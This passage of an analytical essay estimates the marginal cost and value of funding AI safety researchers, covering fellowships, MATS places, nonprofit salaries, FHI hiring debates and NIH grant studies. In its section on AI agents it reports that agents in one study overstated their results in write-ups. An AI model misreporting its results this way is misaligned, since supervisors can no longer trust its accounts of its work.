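The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funds doctoral students through its Vitalik Buterin fellowships. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* gives the terms for students in the United States, Britain and Canada. The institute pays tuition, fees and the stipend of the student's programme up to $40,000 a year for five years, with a possible extension. It also pays $10,000 a year for research expenses such as travel and computing, and invites fellows to workshops with other researchers in the field.

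At the maximum stipend, the fellowship therefore costs $50,000 a year plus tuition and fees, which vary enormously between universities. If tuition and fees were $20,000, a year would cost $70,000, well below the cost of a postdoc. If they were $60,000, a year would cost $110,000, more than a postdoc before overhead. Groups can miss this if they budget for the student as a cheap employee. Santa Barbara's proposed benefit rate for students is only 1.2% of pay, but at the University of California this rate does not cover tuition and fees, which must be budgeted separately.

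It also makes little sense for a donor to fund a single year, because a responsible professor will want to know where most of the money for all five years will come from before admitting a student. Five years cost $350,000 at the lower tuition and $550,000 at the higher one. Students also spend part of their time on courses, and sometimes on teaching. If a student who costs $70,000 a year does research for 70% of the first year, a full researcher-year at that rate costs $100,000.

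Students already enrolled in a doctorate qualify for the fellowship only if they would not otherwise have funding to work on AI existential safety. That condition reduces the risk that the fellowship replaces other funding. The risk is greater for new students, because the department that admits them might have funded them itself.

### A researcher at an independent nonprofit

Independent nonprofits pay no university overhead, but they have to provide for themselves what a university would provide. MATS's accounts give a rough idea of the cost, although most of its staff run fellowships rather than do research. According to Siviq, which reproduces American charities' tax filings, MATS spent $2.93 million in 2024. Benefits and payroll taxes added 19% to its salaries. Management and general costs were $711,000, or 24% of all spending, the same share as 3ie's indirect costs. Nonprofits therefore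 have overhead too, but it is less visible to donors than a university's because it is part of the general budget.

Salaries are the larger difference. MATS's *Head of People* (2026), a job advertisement, offered $160,000 to $240,000 for a senior manager in Berkeley. If a nonprofit paid an experienced researcher the bottom of that range, benefits and payroll taxes at 19% would add $30,400. With $10,000 for computing and travel, the total would be $200,400, about twice the direct cost of a new postdoc.

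| One additional year | New postdoc | Doctoral student | Nonprofit researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary or stipend | $71,491 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $15,657 | None listed | $30,400 |
| Tuition and fees (illustrative) | None | $20,000 to $60,000 | None |
| Computing and travel | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Overhead or management | $5,100 to $48,600 | None listed | $0 to $64,300 |
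| Total | $102,000 to $146,000 | $70,000 to $110,000 | $200,000 to $265,000 |

The nonprofit's upper figure assumes that management grows in proportion to research, at MATS's 2024 ratio. The lower figure assumes that the existing managers can manage one more researcher. The lower figure is probably more accurate for a single hire, and the upper figure for a plan to double the staff.

Dividing a whole budget by the number of researchers gives much larger numbers. GovAI's spending in 2025 comes to almost $300,000 per staff member and $700,000 per researcher, though much of it did not pay for research. Using income instead of spending can make the error worse. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, so an average based on its income would be about two thirds higher than one based on its spending.

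### An additional place at MATS

The price MATS quotes for each additional fellow has risen quickly, from $22,400 in winter 2023–24, when donors on Manifund paid for 8.5 extra places, to $24,400 for the places it offered for summer 2024. In its appeal for the summer places, MATS put the cost of supporting one scholar through the whole programme at about $35,000. The extra places may have been cheaper because part of the $35,000 went on offices and events that MATS would have paid for anyway.

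By the time Kidd was raising money for summer 2025, an extra place also cost $35,000. Kidd gave the later figure of $40,800 in November 2025, in answer to Howard and Tremlett's *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* (2025). The price had risen 82% in about two years.

The earlier $35,000 estimate explicitly excluded staff time. It presumably covered the other things MATS was raising money for, such as stipends, housing, office rent, food, computing, events and travel. Kidd did not say which costs the $40,800 covered, but the terms for summer 2026 allow a rough check. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks. Subtracting these from $40,800 leaves $13,800, or $1,150 a week, which leaves little for staff after paying for housing, meals, travel and other expenses in Berkeley.

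About 75% of fellows continue with MATS funding for another 6 to 12 months. If the stipend stayed at $5,000 a month, admitting one more fellow would commit MATS to a further $22,500 to $45,000 on average, excluding computing. This money also buys more research, so it should not simply be added to the cost of the first 12 weeks. But a donor who pays for one more fellow may be committing MATS to future spending much larger than the donation.

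The $40,800 for 12 weeks is equivalent to about $177,000 a year. That is more than a new postdoc costs, even with overhead at 50%, but MATS is paying for training as well as research.

Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives a more complete breakdown for a fellowship in Cape Town. It puts the cost of a three-month place in early 2026 at about $20,500, equivalent to $82,000 a year. Stipends take 46%, accommodation 10%, research managers 9%, and the charity that holds the programme's money 8%. Computing takes only 2%, or about $410 per fellow, compared with $12,000 at MATS that summer. The budget probably omits some costs, because AI Safety South Africa, which ran the fellowship, had a separate $117,000 grant for its general costs.

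### MATS's total budget divided by its fellows

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations of about $20.9 million in 2025. MATS was then supporting two cohorts of 100 fellows a year, so it received about $104,000 per fellow, more than two and a half times what Kidd said an additional fellow would cost.

Much of this gap may come from money MATS had not yet spent. In 2024 it received $6.3 million and spent 46% of it. If it spent the same share of its 2025 donations, the average was about $48,000 per fellow, not far above the quoted price. The true average could be anywhere in that range, or above it if MATS also drew on the previous year's savings.

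Spending in 2024 is no better as a basis for an average. MATS first operated independently that year, and a second nonprofit was also receiving money for its cohorts, including $2.38 million listed in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. More than a third of MATS's own spending that year went on a category described as general programmes and events for alumni. Dividing the 2024 total by the number of new fellows would therefore leave out part of their cost and include a good deal of money spent on other people.

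### Computing allowances in 2026

The November 2025 price is already out of date because MATS has since raised its computing allowances. The allowance rose from about $4,300 a month for the summer 2026 cohort ($12,000 in total) to $8,000 a month for the autumn cohort. In 2026, MATS advertised limits for the winter 2027 cohort of $8,000 a month for non-technical fellows and $16,000 a month for technical ones. The table converts the monthly amounts to totals for each programme.

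| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $11,500 | $18,400 | $29,900 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | $17,700 | $22,100 | $39,800 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | $17,700 | $44,200 | $61,900 |

A technical fellow who uses the full computing allowance this winter will cost $61,900 in stipend and computing alone, about 50% more than the $40,800 that was supposed to cover the entire cost of a place, though many fellows may use less. Companies also donate some computing, but the amounts are small compared with the allowances. In March 2026, OpenAI gave MATS access to its tools worth an estimated $120,000, about 8% of what 120 summer fellows could spend on computing.

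Anthropic's fellowship is similar to MATS in this respect. It offered each fellow recruited for May and July 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a full year, that would be about $200,000 for the stipend and $180,000 for computing.

With the same allowance of $16,000 a month for computing, instead of $10,000 a year, a new university postdoc would cost about $279,000 a year before overhead, nearly three times as much. A mathematician who needs little more than a laptop would still cost under $100,000. If a group employs both kinds of researcher, its average cost per researcher is a poor estimate of c for either. A donor needs to know which kind the group would hire next, and whether the donation or the group's existing credits would cover the computing.

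### Staff, mentors and earlier training

A price that leaves out staff is accurate if the existing staff can support one more fellow, but it is less accurate for a large expansion. When MATS made its $35,000 estimate, it had eight full-time staff and had recently hosted a cohort of 60. By May 2026 it had about 45 employees for a summer cohort of 120, and it planned to have more than 90 employees within a year. Cohort size had doubled while the staff had grown more than fivefold. Some of the new staff were there for the third cohort, the extensions and the London office, but the staff costs left out of the $35,000 estimate were clearly not fixed.

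As an illustration, if each of the 45 employees costs $150,000 a year and MATS takes 300 fellows, staff cost $22,500 per fellow. Adding this to the November 2025 price of $40,800 brings it to $63,300.

Mentors' time is harder to price. According to MATS, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, one of the host organisations. Many mentors work for AI companies, research nonprofits or the UK government, which presumably keep paying their salaries. If a mentor spends three hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, and that time is worth $200 an hour, it adds a cost of $7,200 that MATS's accounts would not include.

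The hourly rate may also be the wrong measure, because the field gives up whatever the mentor would otherwise have done. If a good mentor's research is worth far more than their salary, budgets understate what the field gives up for an extra fellow. But mentoring can also be worth more than the work it replaces. Neel Nanda, who has mentored dozens of MATS fellows, wrote on Manifund that the programme let him mentor many more people than he could have alone, and that he thought this had greatly increased his impact.

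Most MATS fellows arrive with years of education, and some have earlier training in AI safety. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, costs $600 to $3,000 per participant, and some of its participants have gone on to MATS. An estimate of what it costs the field to produce a researcher should include such amounts. A donor considering one more MATS place should usually leave them out, because others have already spent the money and won't get it back if MATS rejects the applicant. The donor should include them if the gift would also lead the earlier programmes to expand to supply the extra applicants.

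## What another researcher adds to a group

The last factor in the formula for extra papers is m, the number of papers that another researcher-year adds to a group's total. It includes the newcomer's own papers, but a newcomer also affects how much everyone else gets done:

**m = p + n × d**

A newcomer changes the group's yearly output by p + nd papers, where p is the number of papers the newcomer writes in a year, n is the number of researchers already in the group, and d is the average change in how many papers each of them writes in a year. In a group of ten, a small change in everyone else's work can matter more than the newcomer's own papers.

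### Supervision and missing skills

Suppose the director of the invented group spends 20 hours a week supervising its ten researchers, or two hours each. If an eleventh joins and gets an equal share, each of the others loses about 11 minutes a week. But newcomers usually need more help. If this one takes four hours a week, the others get 1.6 hours each, a fifth less than before. The table shows how different hires could affect a group whose researchers each write two papers a year.

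| New hire | Newcomer's own papers | Change in the other ten's papers | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who has no effect on the others | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Researcher whose arrival costs the others 5% of their output | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Researcher whose arrival costs the others 10% of their output | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Engineer who writes no papers but raises the others' output by 10% | 0 | +2 | 2 |

A hire who reduces the others' output by 10% is easy to misjudge, because the newcomer's publication list looks as good as anyone's and each colleague loses only a fifth of a paper. The engineer adds two papers a year, but a donor who searched for the engineer's name might find none of them.

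A missing skill is worth most when several projects are waiting for it. The first engineer to join a group of theorists may restart three stalled projects, leaving fewer for the second. Similarly, the invented group needs a second supervisor only when it wants a thirteenth researcher.

How quickly p falls from one hire to the next depends on the applicants. A group that turned away twenty people it would gladly have employed can take one more with little loss of quality, but a group that had three serious applicants for two posts may have nobody left worth hiring. A donor can ask the director who the runner-up for the last post was and where that person went. If the runner-up now does similar research at another safety group, hiring them would have produced few extra papers overall, because the other group would have lost nearly as many as the first gained.

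### The exchange about FHI in 2011

An excellent recruit can also work on something the donor doesn't care about. LessWrong users discussed this in 2011 in an exchange about FHI, the Oxford institute. It began with a reader who doubted that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, would ever publish AI safety research in journals. The reader offered it $10 for each peer-reviewed paper, or $20 for a technical one, and did not expect to pay at all in the next 50 years.

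Carl Shulman pointed out that FHI already turned money into papers on these subjects and, as part of Oxford, had an advantage in hiring academics. Another reader asked whether additional donations would produce more papers, or whether Shulman's point applied only to FHI's funding as a whole.

The answer, apparently also from Shulman, was that FHI was limited by marginal funds and would have created more positions if it had had the money. New hires were less productive than Nick Bostrom on average, because it is hard to get academics to pursue an agenda other than their own. But a donor could estimate what another hire would add by averaging across the last several.

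This did not persuade the questioner, who could see only Bostrom and Anders Sandberg working on risks from AI, and perhaps the economist Robin Hanson, if he counted as FHI staff. Some of the extra money would presumably go to relevant research, but the questioner thought much less than half would.

Shulman guessed that FHI got about one researcher as useful as Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord for every two or three people it hired. Some of the others had done essentially nothing on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. A two-year postdoc cost $200,000, so by that guess each strong researcher cost FHI $200,000 to $300,000 a year. If a strong hire writes two relevant papers a year and the others write none, m is between 0.67 and 1.

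Bostrom then joined in and blamed FHI's shortage of unrestricted money and guaranteed future funding. The questioner asked what fraction of an unrestricted dollar would produce a dollar's worth of research on the topics that mattered to the Singularity Institute's supporters. Bostrom answered, "A high fraction," but added that a dollar's worth of research is not well defined, since so much depends on who receives the dollar.

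He also described the choices FHI faced in hiring. It could hire a weaker researcher with a long record in the field, or a slightly stronger one who might drift into irrelevant work. It could recruit someone who was already contributing elsewhere, or try to involve someone who otherwise never would. If FHI's conferences and discussions drew outsiders into the field, the fraction might be larger than one.

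Shulman's and Bostrom's explanations have different consequences for a donor. An unrestricted gift would have freed recruits to work on AI if restricted grants were keeping them away from it, but would have paid for more work on their old subjects if they preferred those. The case of Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher of mind, fits both explanations. While linked to FHI he wrote on topics such as John Locke's answer to a puzzle about perception, and he later left for a regular philosophy job. A postdoc who will soon have to compete for such a job has a strong reason to keep publishing in philosophy, even if the institute would prefer other work. A promise of longer funding might have weakened that reason.

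### Judging the next hire by the last few

The question came up again that September, when *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Kaj_Sotala, 2011) compared the output of the two institutes. In the comments, Shulman applied his own method, using four past hires (Rafaela, Rebecca, Stuart and Eric) as a guide to the next one. He said that, from the point of view of existential risk, they included "some hits and some misses".

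This is a better guide than Bostrom's record, since no donation was going to produce another researcher like him. Open Philanthropy later proposed much the same test for MIRI. Larks objected that new staff can do well while the group's total output hardly rises, and that objection applies here too. The test can also understate what new staff add. According to one of the 2011 replies, other FHI staff had helped with many of Bostrom's and Sandberg's publications, including a book on catastrophic risks. A donor who counted only the newcomers' own relevant papers would have given them no credit for that help.

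Four people are also a very small sample. Suppose 40% of FHI's hires turned out well, in line with Shulman's guess. A sample of four would include no successes 13% of the time, and three or four successes 18% of the time. Nearly a third of donors who used the method would therefore estimate a success rate that was much too low or much too high, even if they judged each person correctly.

David Althaus, another commenter, worried that five FHI research associates seemed uninterested in existential risk. Kaj_Sotala then found in FHI's annual report that associates were unpaid, so most of them did not show what a donation would buy. Mandelbaum was an exception because, as Shulman explained, FHI had paid him as a postdoc before he left. Althaus also noticed that FHI appeared to have spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget for 2006–07, which seemed inconsistent with the claim that it lacked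 only money. Nobody in the discussion could explain this, and Althaus said he might have misread the tables.

If Bostrom was right about restrictions, the grants that paid for the last few hires also shaped what those researchers worked on. Their record would then be a fair guide to the effect of another restricted grant but would underestimate the effect of an unrestricted gift. A donor should therefore ask who paid for each recent hire and on what terms.

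The method also ignores the fact that a group can keep the people who do well. Shulman thought that weaker researchers were more likely to leave FHI, so the good ones accumulated. At 2011 prices and a 40% success rate, FHI would spend $500,000 on an average of 2.5 postdocs to get one strong researcher for two years, or $250,000 a year. If that person stayed another six years at $100,000 a year, the total would be $1.1 million for eight years, or $137,500 a year. The first donor gets some credit for the later six years, but someone else has to fund them.

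A group's existing staff tend to look better than its new hires, even if its hiring standards never fall, because the existing staff are the ones who succeeded and stayed. A donor who compares a first-year postdoc with a colleague in their tenth year may infer diminishing returns that don't exist.

### Earmarked posts

Another suggestion in the 2011 exchange was to fund a position specifically on machine intelligence. FHI would then have to hire someone to work on that subject, and donors could easily check what that person produced. The $200,000 for one postdoc was enough for this to matter, although a sceptic assumed it would take very large earmarked donations.

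Earmarking suited FHI unusually well, because it had too little free money to fill such a post anyway.

Restricting a post to AI also reduces the choice of candidates. Suppose the best applicant for an open post would write three papers a year, one of them on AI, while the best applicant for an AI post would write one and a half, all on AI. A donor who cares only about AI gets 50% more AI papers from the restricted post. The institute, which presumably values the other two papers, would prefer the stronger applicant. If the donor has misjudged which questions about AI matter, the restriction also prevents the institute from correcting the mistake.

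### A dispute about the marginal MATS fellow

Training programmes admit people in cohorts, so they have to decide whom to take last for each one. A blogger set off a long argument about this by asking readers with experience in AI alignment how they valued various goods. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses and disqualified the others, most of them for failing a comprehension check.

Respondents compared the value of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS with that of other goods, such as an AI journalist or $1 million for a sensible grantmaker who shared their values. The median value of a researcher was $125,000, so the grantmaker's $1 million was worth eight researchers. The blogger rounded the figure to $100,000 for some of the results, warned that individual answers varied widely, and recommended using the results only as a very rough starting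 point.

Some readers found the results hard to believe. One objected that respondents had valued a five-point improvement in American AI policy about the same as 13 technical academics, and thought people in the alignment community greatly overrated themselves. Another analysed the answers and found that people who valued one kind of technical work tended to value others, and likewise for policy and outreach. This suggests that respondents' views were fairly consistent, though they could still be wrong.

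A commenter who evidently worked with MATS then pointed out that $100,000 was four or five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. This agrees with the $22,400 to $24,400 that MATS was quoting for an extra place around then. A reader might conclude that MATS was very good value.

Another commenter replied that the marginal graduate is worse than the median one, and the blogger had specified a typical graduate. The commenter added that most fellows had already spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading about the field or had been involved in its institutions, and someone had to pay for that preparation too. The commenter thought MATS probably should get more money, but that this comparison did not show it.

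The MATS commenter doubted that the marginal fellow was much worse than the typical fellow. Some fellows had done far better or far worse than expected, even after MATS had reviewed their research plans. An extra place also often let MATS support a mentor it would otherwise have had to leave out, and that mentor might look for something quite different in a fellow. The critic was not persuaded and asked why, if the marginal fellow was really better than the median, MATS didn't reject its worst fellows and admit better ones. The critic thought that with half the money, MATS would keep the stronger applicants and the average would rise.

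By the end, the MATS commenter agreed with the critic that, other things being equal, a marginal fellow is worth less than a typical one, and the two mostly disagreed about how much less. If applicants formed a single ranking, the marginal fellow might be worth less than 80% of a typical one, and the original claim should have been three to four times the cost instead of four to five. But mentors choose their own fellows, and two mentors rarely compete for the same person, so the next fellow can be some mentor's first choice rather than the next person down a common list.

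This answers the idea of a single ranking well, but the same problem then arises with mentors. If MATS supports the best available mentors first, the next mentor is probably weaker than the average one, and the research they supervise may be weaker too. The effect of an extra place depends on whether it adds a fellow for an existing mentor or brings in a new mentor, so a donor should ask MATS which it would be.

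The MATS commenter also reported that the sixth cohort was larger than any before it and, according to mentors, more skilled. This is weak evidence about the margin, because applicants may have improved from one year to the next. The weakest member of the sixth cohort could then be better than the median of the fifth but still worse than the median of the sixth. Others argued, without offering data, about whether size itself attracts good people. One suggested that the best might come only to a large enough group, another predicted that a larger programme would put them off, and a third thought they cared most about finding collaborators in their exact area.

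Both sides may have been using the wrong comparison. One commenter thought that impact could vary by a factor of 10,000 or more even among people who fitted the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher. When a few people produce most of the value, the median fellow is a poor guide to the average. Suppose that in a cohort of ten, one fellow produces 100 units of value and the other nine produce one unit each. The median is 1 and the average is 10.9. If the marginal fellow has a one-in-twenty chance of producing 100 units, instead of one in ten, and otherwise produces one unit, their expected value is 5.95, which is almost six times the median but little more than half the average.

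How much the dispute matters to a donor depends on the price of a place. If a typical graduate is worth $125,000, an extra place is worth buying when the extra fellow's value, as a fraction of a typical graduate's, is greater than the price divided by $125,000.

| Extra place at MATS | Price | Break-even value of the extra fellow, relative to a typical graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | 20% |
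| November 2025 estimate | $40,800 | 33% |
| Winter 2027, technical: stipend and full computing allowance only | $61,900 | 50% |

In 2024, it hardly mattered whether the marginal fellow was worth 80% or 50% of a typical one, because both were well above the 20% needed to justify the cost. This winter, with housing and staff on top of the $61,900, a fellow worth 50% would not justify the full price. However, the $125,000 is also out of date, because funding for the field has grown so much that people might now give up more money for an additional researcher. The survey's figure is also for an additional researcher, so a fellow who would have joined the field without MATS is worth less, however good they are.

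### AI agents as an alternative to a hire

A group with $120,000 could now spend it on computing instead of hiring someone, and have AI agents run its experiments. This would also avoid the shortage of applicants.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent. The first question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for analysing tables expects. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model,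 separate computing credits and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did the engineering without human help and used hundreds of hours of computing on real experiments. They produced good literature reviews, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and never fundamentally changed course. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats.

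Giving the agents more money would probably have made no difference, because each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues report that one agent used just over a third of its budget and the other about 40%, or roughly $1,000 to $1,250 each, although both could see how much was left and were encouraged to spend it. This is the pattern Cunningham described, in which agents either do a task cheaply or fail at it however much is spent. A new postdoc costs about $1,600 for six days before overhead, so the agents were somewhat cheaper per day, not counting the cost of computing for experiments.

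Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approaches. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one experiment, which makes it less likely that one particular model or the software around it caused the failures.

Agents do much better when a program can score their work. The same paper lists cases in which they beat a human baseline, including one in safety research, where agents improved methods for training a stronger model using supervision from a weaker one. A group whose work can be scored this way, or whose proofs a computer can check, may now get more from additional computing power than from another postdoc.

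Inventing a new method is harder, even when a program can measure how well the method works. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to match the gain from a recent human technique they had not seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The leading models of the time achieved at most 15% of the gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, so a supervisor could not have relied on them without checking.

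Companies have since replaced these models with better ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested both models in its title and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can fail this demanding test and still take over much of an employee's work.

Agents may therefore replace some hires much better than others. They can probably do much of the work of an engineer who builds and runs experiments, but a group still needs a person to choose the questions and notice when a project has failed. Agents also don't remove the limit on supervision. The expert reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments took days, so a professor who commissioned ten such papers and spent two days on each would lose a month of working time. AI reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts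 later raised, which could save a professor some time with students' drafts, but one of them recommended accepting early versions of both papers.

The group could also spend the $120,000 on agents for its ten current researchers, or $1,000 a month each. If that raised everyone's output by 10%, the group would produce two more papers a year. Hiring an eleventh researcher as good as the rest would add the same number, but the director would have to train them. If the ten already had allowances like the $16,000 a month that MATS offers its technical fellows, another $1,000 would probably change very little.

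## Evidence on extra funding from other sciences

A donor who judges a safety group by its last four hires has very little evidence. Biomedical research offers far larger samples, mainly because of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency with a budget of about $48 billion a year. The NIH keeps records of both funded and rejected applications, so economists can follow what happened to the applicants it rejected.

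### Why rich and poor groups are a bad comparison

*Big Science vs. Little Science* examines the effect of funding by comparing researchers with larger and smaller grants from Canada's research council for natural sciences and engineering. Those with larger grants scored higher on every measure of impact, but funding accounted for at most 28% of the variation in impact between researchers.

Even this weak relationship may overstate the effect of funding, because good scientists attract money. Suppose one group spends $2 million and writes 20 papers, while another spends $1 million and writes eight. The extra million appears to have produced 12 papers, at about $83,000 each. But if the first group has a better professor, who would have written 15 papers with $1 million, the extra million produced only five, at $200,000 each.

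Studies of overhead have the same problem. Across 5,143 mental-health projects, *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* reports 0.30 more papers for each 10% increase in the university's overhead rate. The extra overhead might have paid for better support, or the universities that charge more might employ stronger researchers.

The error can also be in the opposite direction, because some research is expensive and slow. *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* covers 27,016 grants that the NIH awarded from 2008 to 2014. Clinical trials took seven or eight months longer than other projects to produce a first paper. A laboratory that runs trials may therefore have a large budget and a short publication list, even if it wastes nothing.

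### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

Reviewers score applications to the NIH, and many of its institutes used to fund the best ones down to a cut-off. An application that just made the cut-off is usually about as good as one that just missed it. If the applicants who just made it go on to publish more than those who just missed it, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

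The line is never perfectly sharp. Some applicants below it get a grant anyway, perhaps by applying again, and some above it don't. The comparison corrects for this as follows:

**effect of a grant = (papers just above the line − papers just below) ÷ (share funded just above − share funded just below)**

Suppose 80% of applicants just above the funding line and 20% of those just below it end up with a grant, and those above the line publish 0.6 more papers per person. The difference in the share funded is also 0.6, so the effect of a grant is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one paper.

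*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined every application for the NIH's standard research grant, the R01, from 1980 to 2000. It found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

These figures give both an average and a marginal cost per paper. If one extra paper is a 7% increase, applicants would have published about 14 papers without the grant and 15 with it. An evaluator who credited all 15 to the grant would calculate an average cost of about $113,000 per paper. But the grant added only one paper, so the marginal cost to the NIH was $1.7 million, 15 times as much. These scientists also had other funding, so the true average was higher than $113,000 and the gap was smaller than this, though still very large.

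Counting the papers linked to a grant has the same fault. The grants from 2008 to 2014 averaged 17 linked papers each, which would be $100,000 per paper at Jacob and Lefgren's figure of $1.7 million per grant.

| What counts as the grant's output | Papers | Cost per paper, at $1.7 million per grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers linked to the grant (grants from 2008 to 2014) | 17 | $100,000 |
| Everything a successful applicant published in five years | 15 | $113,000 |
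| Papers that would not otherwise have appeared | 1 | $1.7 million |

Jacob and Lefgren thought their result was consistent with a competitive market for funding, in which scientists who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. They did not conclude that research money achieves almost nothing. If losers found other funding, winners would have had much less than $1.7 million more to spend than losers. If the losers replaced 80% of the money, for example, the difference was $340,000, so an extra paper cost $340,000 in additional spending. The other funders could also have supported somebody else if the loser had won the NIH grant. The comparison leaves out that person's papers, so it understates what the grant did for science as a whole.

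Their result also applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff, so it is weak evidence of what the NIH's strongest applicants would do without a grant. This matters less to a donor, since an extra donation is likely to pay for borderline work too.

Estimates of the effect of extra funding in other sciences vary widely. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares winners and losers of a Russian grant competition in medicine and finds no effect on the number of papers or citations, even after adjusting for how much each applicant had published before. The largest effect its author found in earlier work was about six extra papers over four years, for a competition in physics. The author knew of no randomised study of the question.

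### Effects on a whole field

Comparing individual scientists misses a grant's effects on other people. A scientist who wins a grant may publish something that a rival would otherwise have published a few months later, or may produce a method that a hundred others use. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by comparing whole areas of research. It used quirks in the NIH's peer-review rules that gave some areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise, and traced the grants to patents held by companies.

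An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 patents, or one for every $4.3 million. An earlier version of the estimate, in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), was 3.1 patents, or one for every $3.2 million. The difference between the two versions shows how much such figures depend on the method. Patents also vary in value at least as much as papers do, and plenty of useful medical research never leads to a patent.

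In 2025, when the US government was proposing to cut the NIH's budget by 40%, Azoulay returned to the subject with Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat. Clancy describes their work in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* They identified the 40% of grants made between 1980 and 2007 with the worst review scores, which a smaller NIH would presumably not have funded. They then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved in this century.

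According to Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research*, 59.4% of the 557 drugs had patents that cited NIH-funded work, and 51.4% had patents that cited work from the grants at risk, the bottom 40%. A single citation counts as a link, and most drugs build on many papers, so 51.4% is not the share of drugs that would be missing if the NIH had been smaller. If a drug's patents drew on four NIH grants at random, the chance that at least one was in the bottom 40% would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Among the drugs linked to any NIH-funded work, the share linked to at-risk grants is also 87% (51.4 ÷ 59.4). Many of these drugs might have appeared anyway, because some of the scientists would have found other funding or the companies could have managed without one of the papers they cited.

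A stricter measure, which is more useful to a donor, counts only drugs whose patents directly acknowledged NIH support. These made up just 7.1% of the drugs, or about 40, and about 14 of them (35%) had patents that named a grant at risk. Grants at risk were 40% of the total, so on this measure the worst-scored grants did almost as well as the rest, and the NIH's marginal grant may not have been much worse than its average one. The numbers are too small to prove this, and the study left out vaccines, diagnostics, devices and biologics (drugs made from living cells). Still, it suggests that a panel's ranking of applicants predicts what they will achieve less well than the panel probably believes.

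### Group size

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, measured group size in people instead of money. They emailed 2,849 biologists at British universities to ask how many people worked for them, and matched 398 usable replies to the papers each biologist had published in the previous five years. The average group had 7.3 members, including its leader, and published 22 papers. The straight line that best fitted the data was

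**papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)**

The average output was 3.0 papers per person (22 ÷ 7.3). Each additional member was associated with 1.9 more papers, or 63% of that average. A group 10% larger published about 6% more papers.

Cook and colleagues tested whether each new member added less than the last. A curve that allowed for this fitted no better than the straight line, so the tenth member seemed to add as much as the third. Output per person fell because the leader's large contribution was spread over more people, so the fall is not evidence that large groups are badly run. A productive leader who is already in place therefore has the opposite effect to a fixed cost, and the average paper costs less than the next one.

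Suppose, using invented salaries, that each member costs $100,000 a year, or $500,000 over five years, and the leader costs twice as much. Over five years, the average group spends $4.15 million on 22 papers, or about $189,000 each, while another member adds 1.9 papers for $500,000, or about $263,000 each. If the university pays the leader's salary, the average cost to the group's funders falls to about $143,000 per paper, but the marginal cost stays at $263,000. A donor who relied on the average would underestimate the cost of the next paper by almost half.

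Cook and colleagues concluded that public funders should pay for more group leaders instead of larger groups, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as a leader. They conceded that the additional leaders would probably be worse than the current ones.

Their figures also imply that in an average group another postdoc adds about twice as many papers as another doctoral student. At the American costs given earlier, a postdoc costs only a third to a half more than a student, so the postdoc would be cheaper per paper. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference between postdocs and students just missed the usual standard of statistical significance and was even less clear for papers on which the group's leader was first or last author. Technicians made no measurable difference, though groups had only half a technician on average.

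All of this evidence is correlational, and better biologists probably attract larger groups, in which case an extra member adds fewer than 1.9 papers. Cook and colleagues also asked about group size on a single day but counted five years of papers, so a group that had just doubled would look unproductive. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in output, so other differences between groups could matter a great deal.

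Other research on scale is divided. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 studies. Of the 12 that reached a single conclusion about research teams, three found increasing returns, three diminishing returns and three constant returns. Increasing returns were much more common in studies of whole universities and institutes (nine of 13), perhaps because large institutions can share expensive equipment.

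### A scientist's second and third grants

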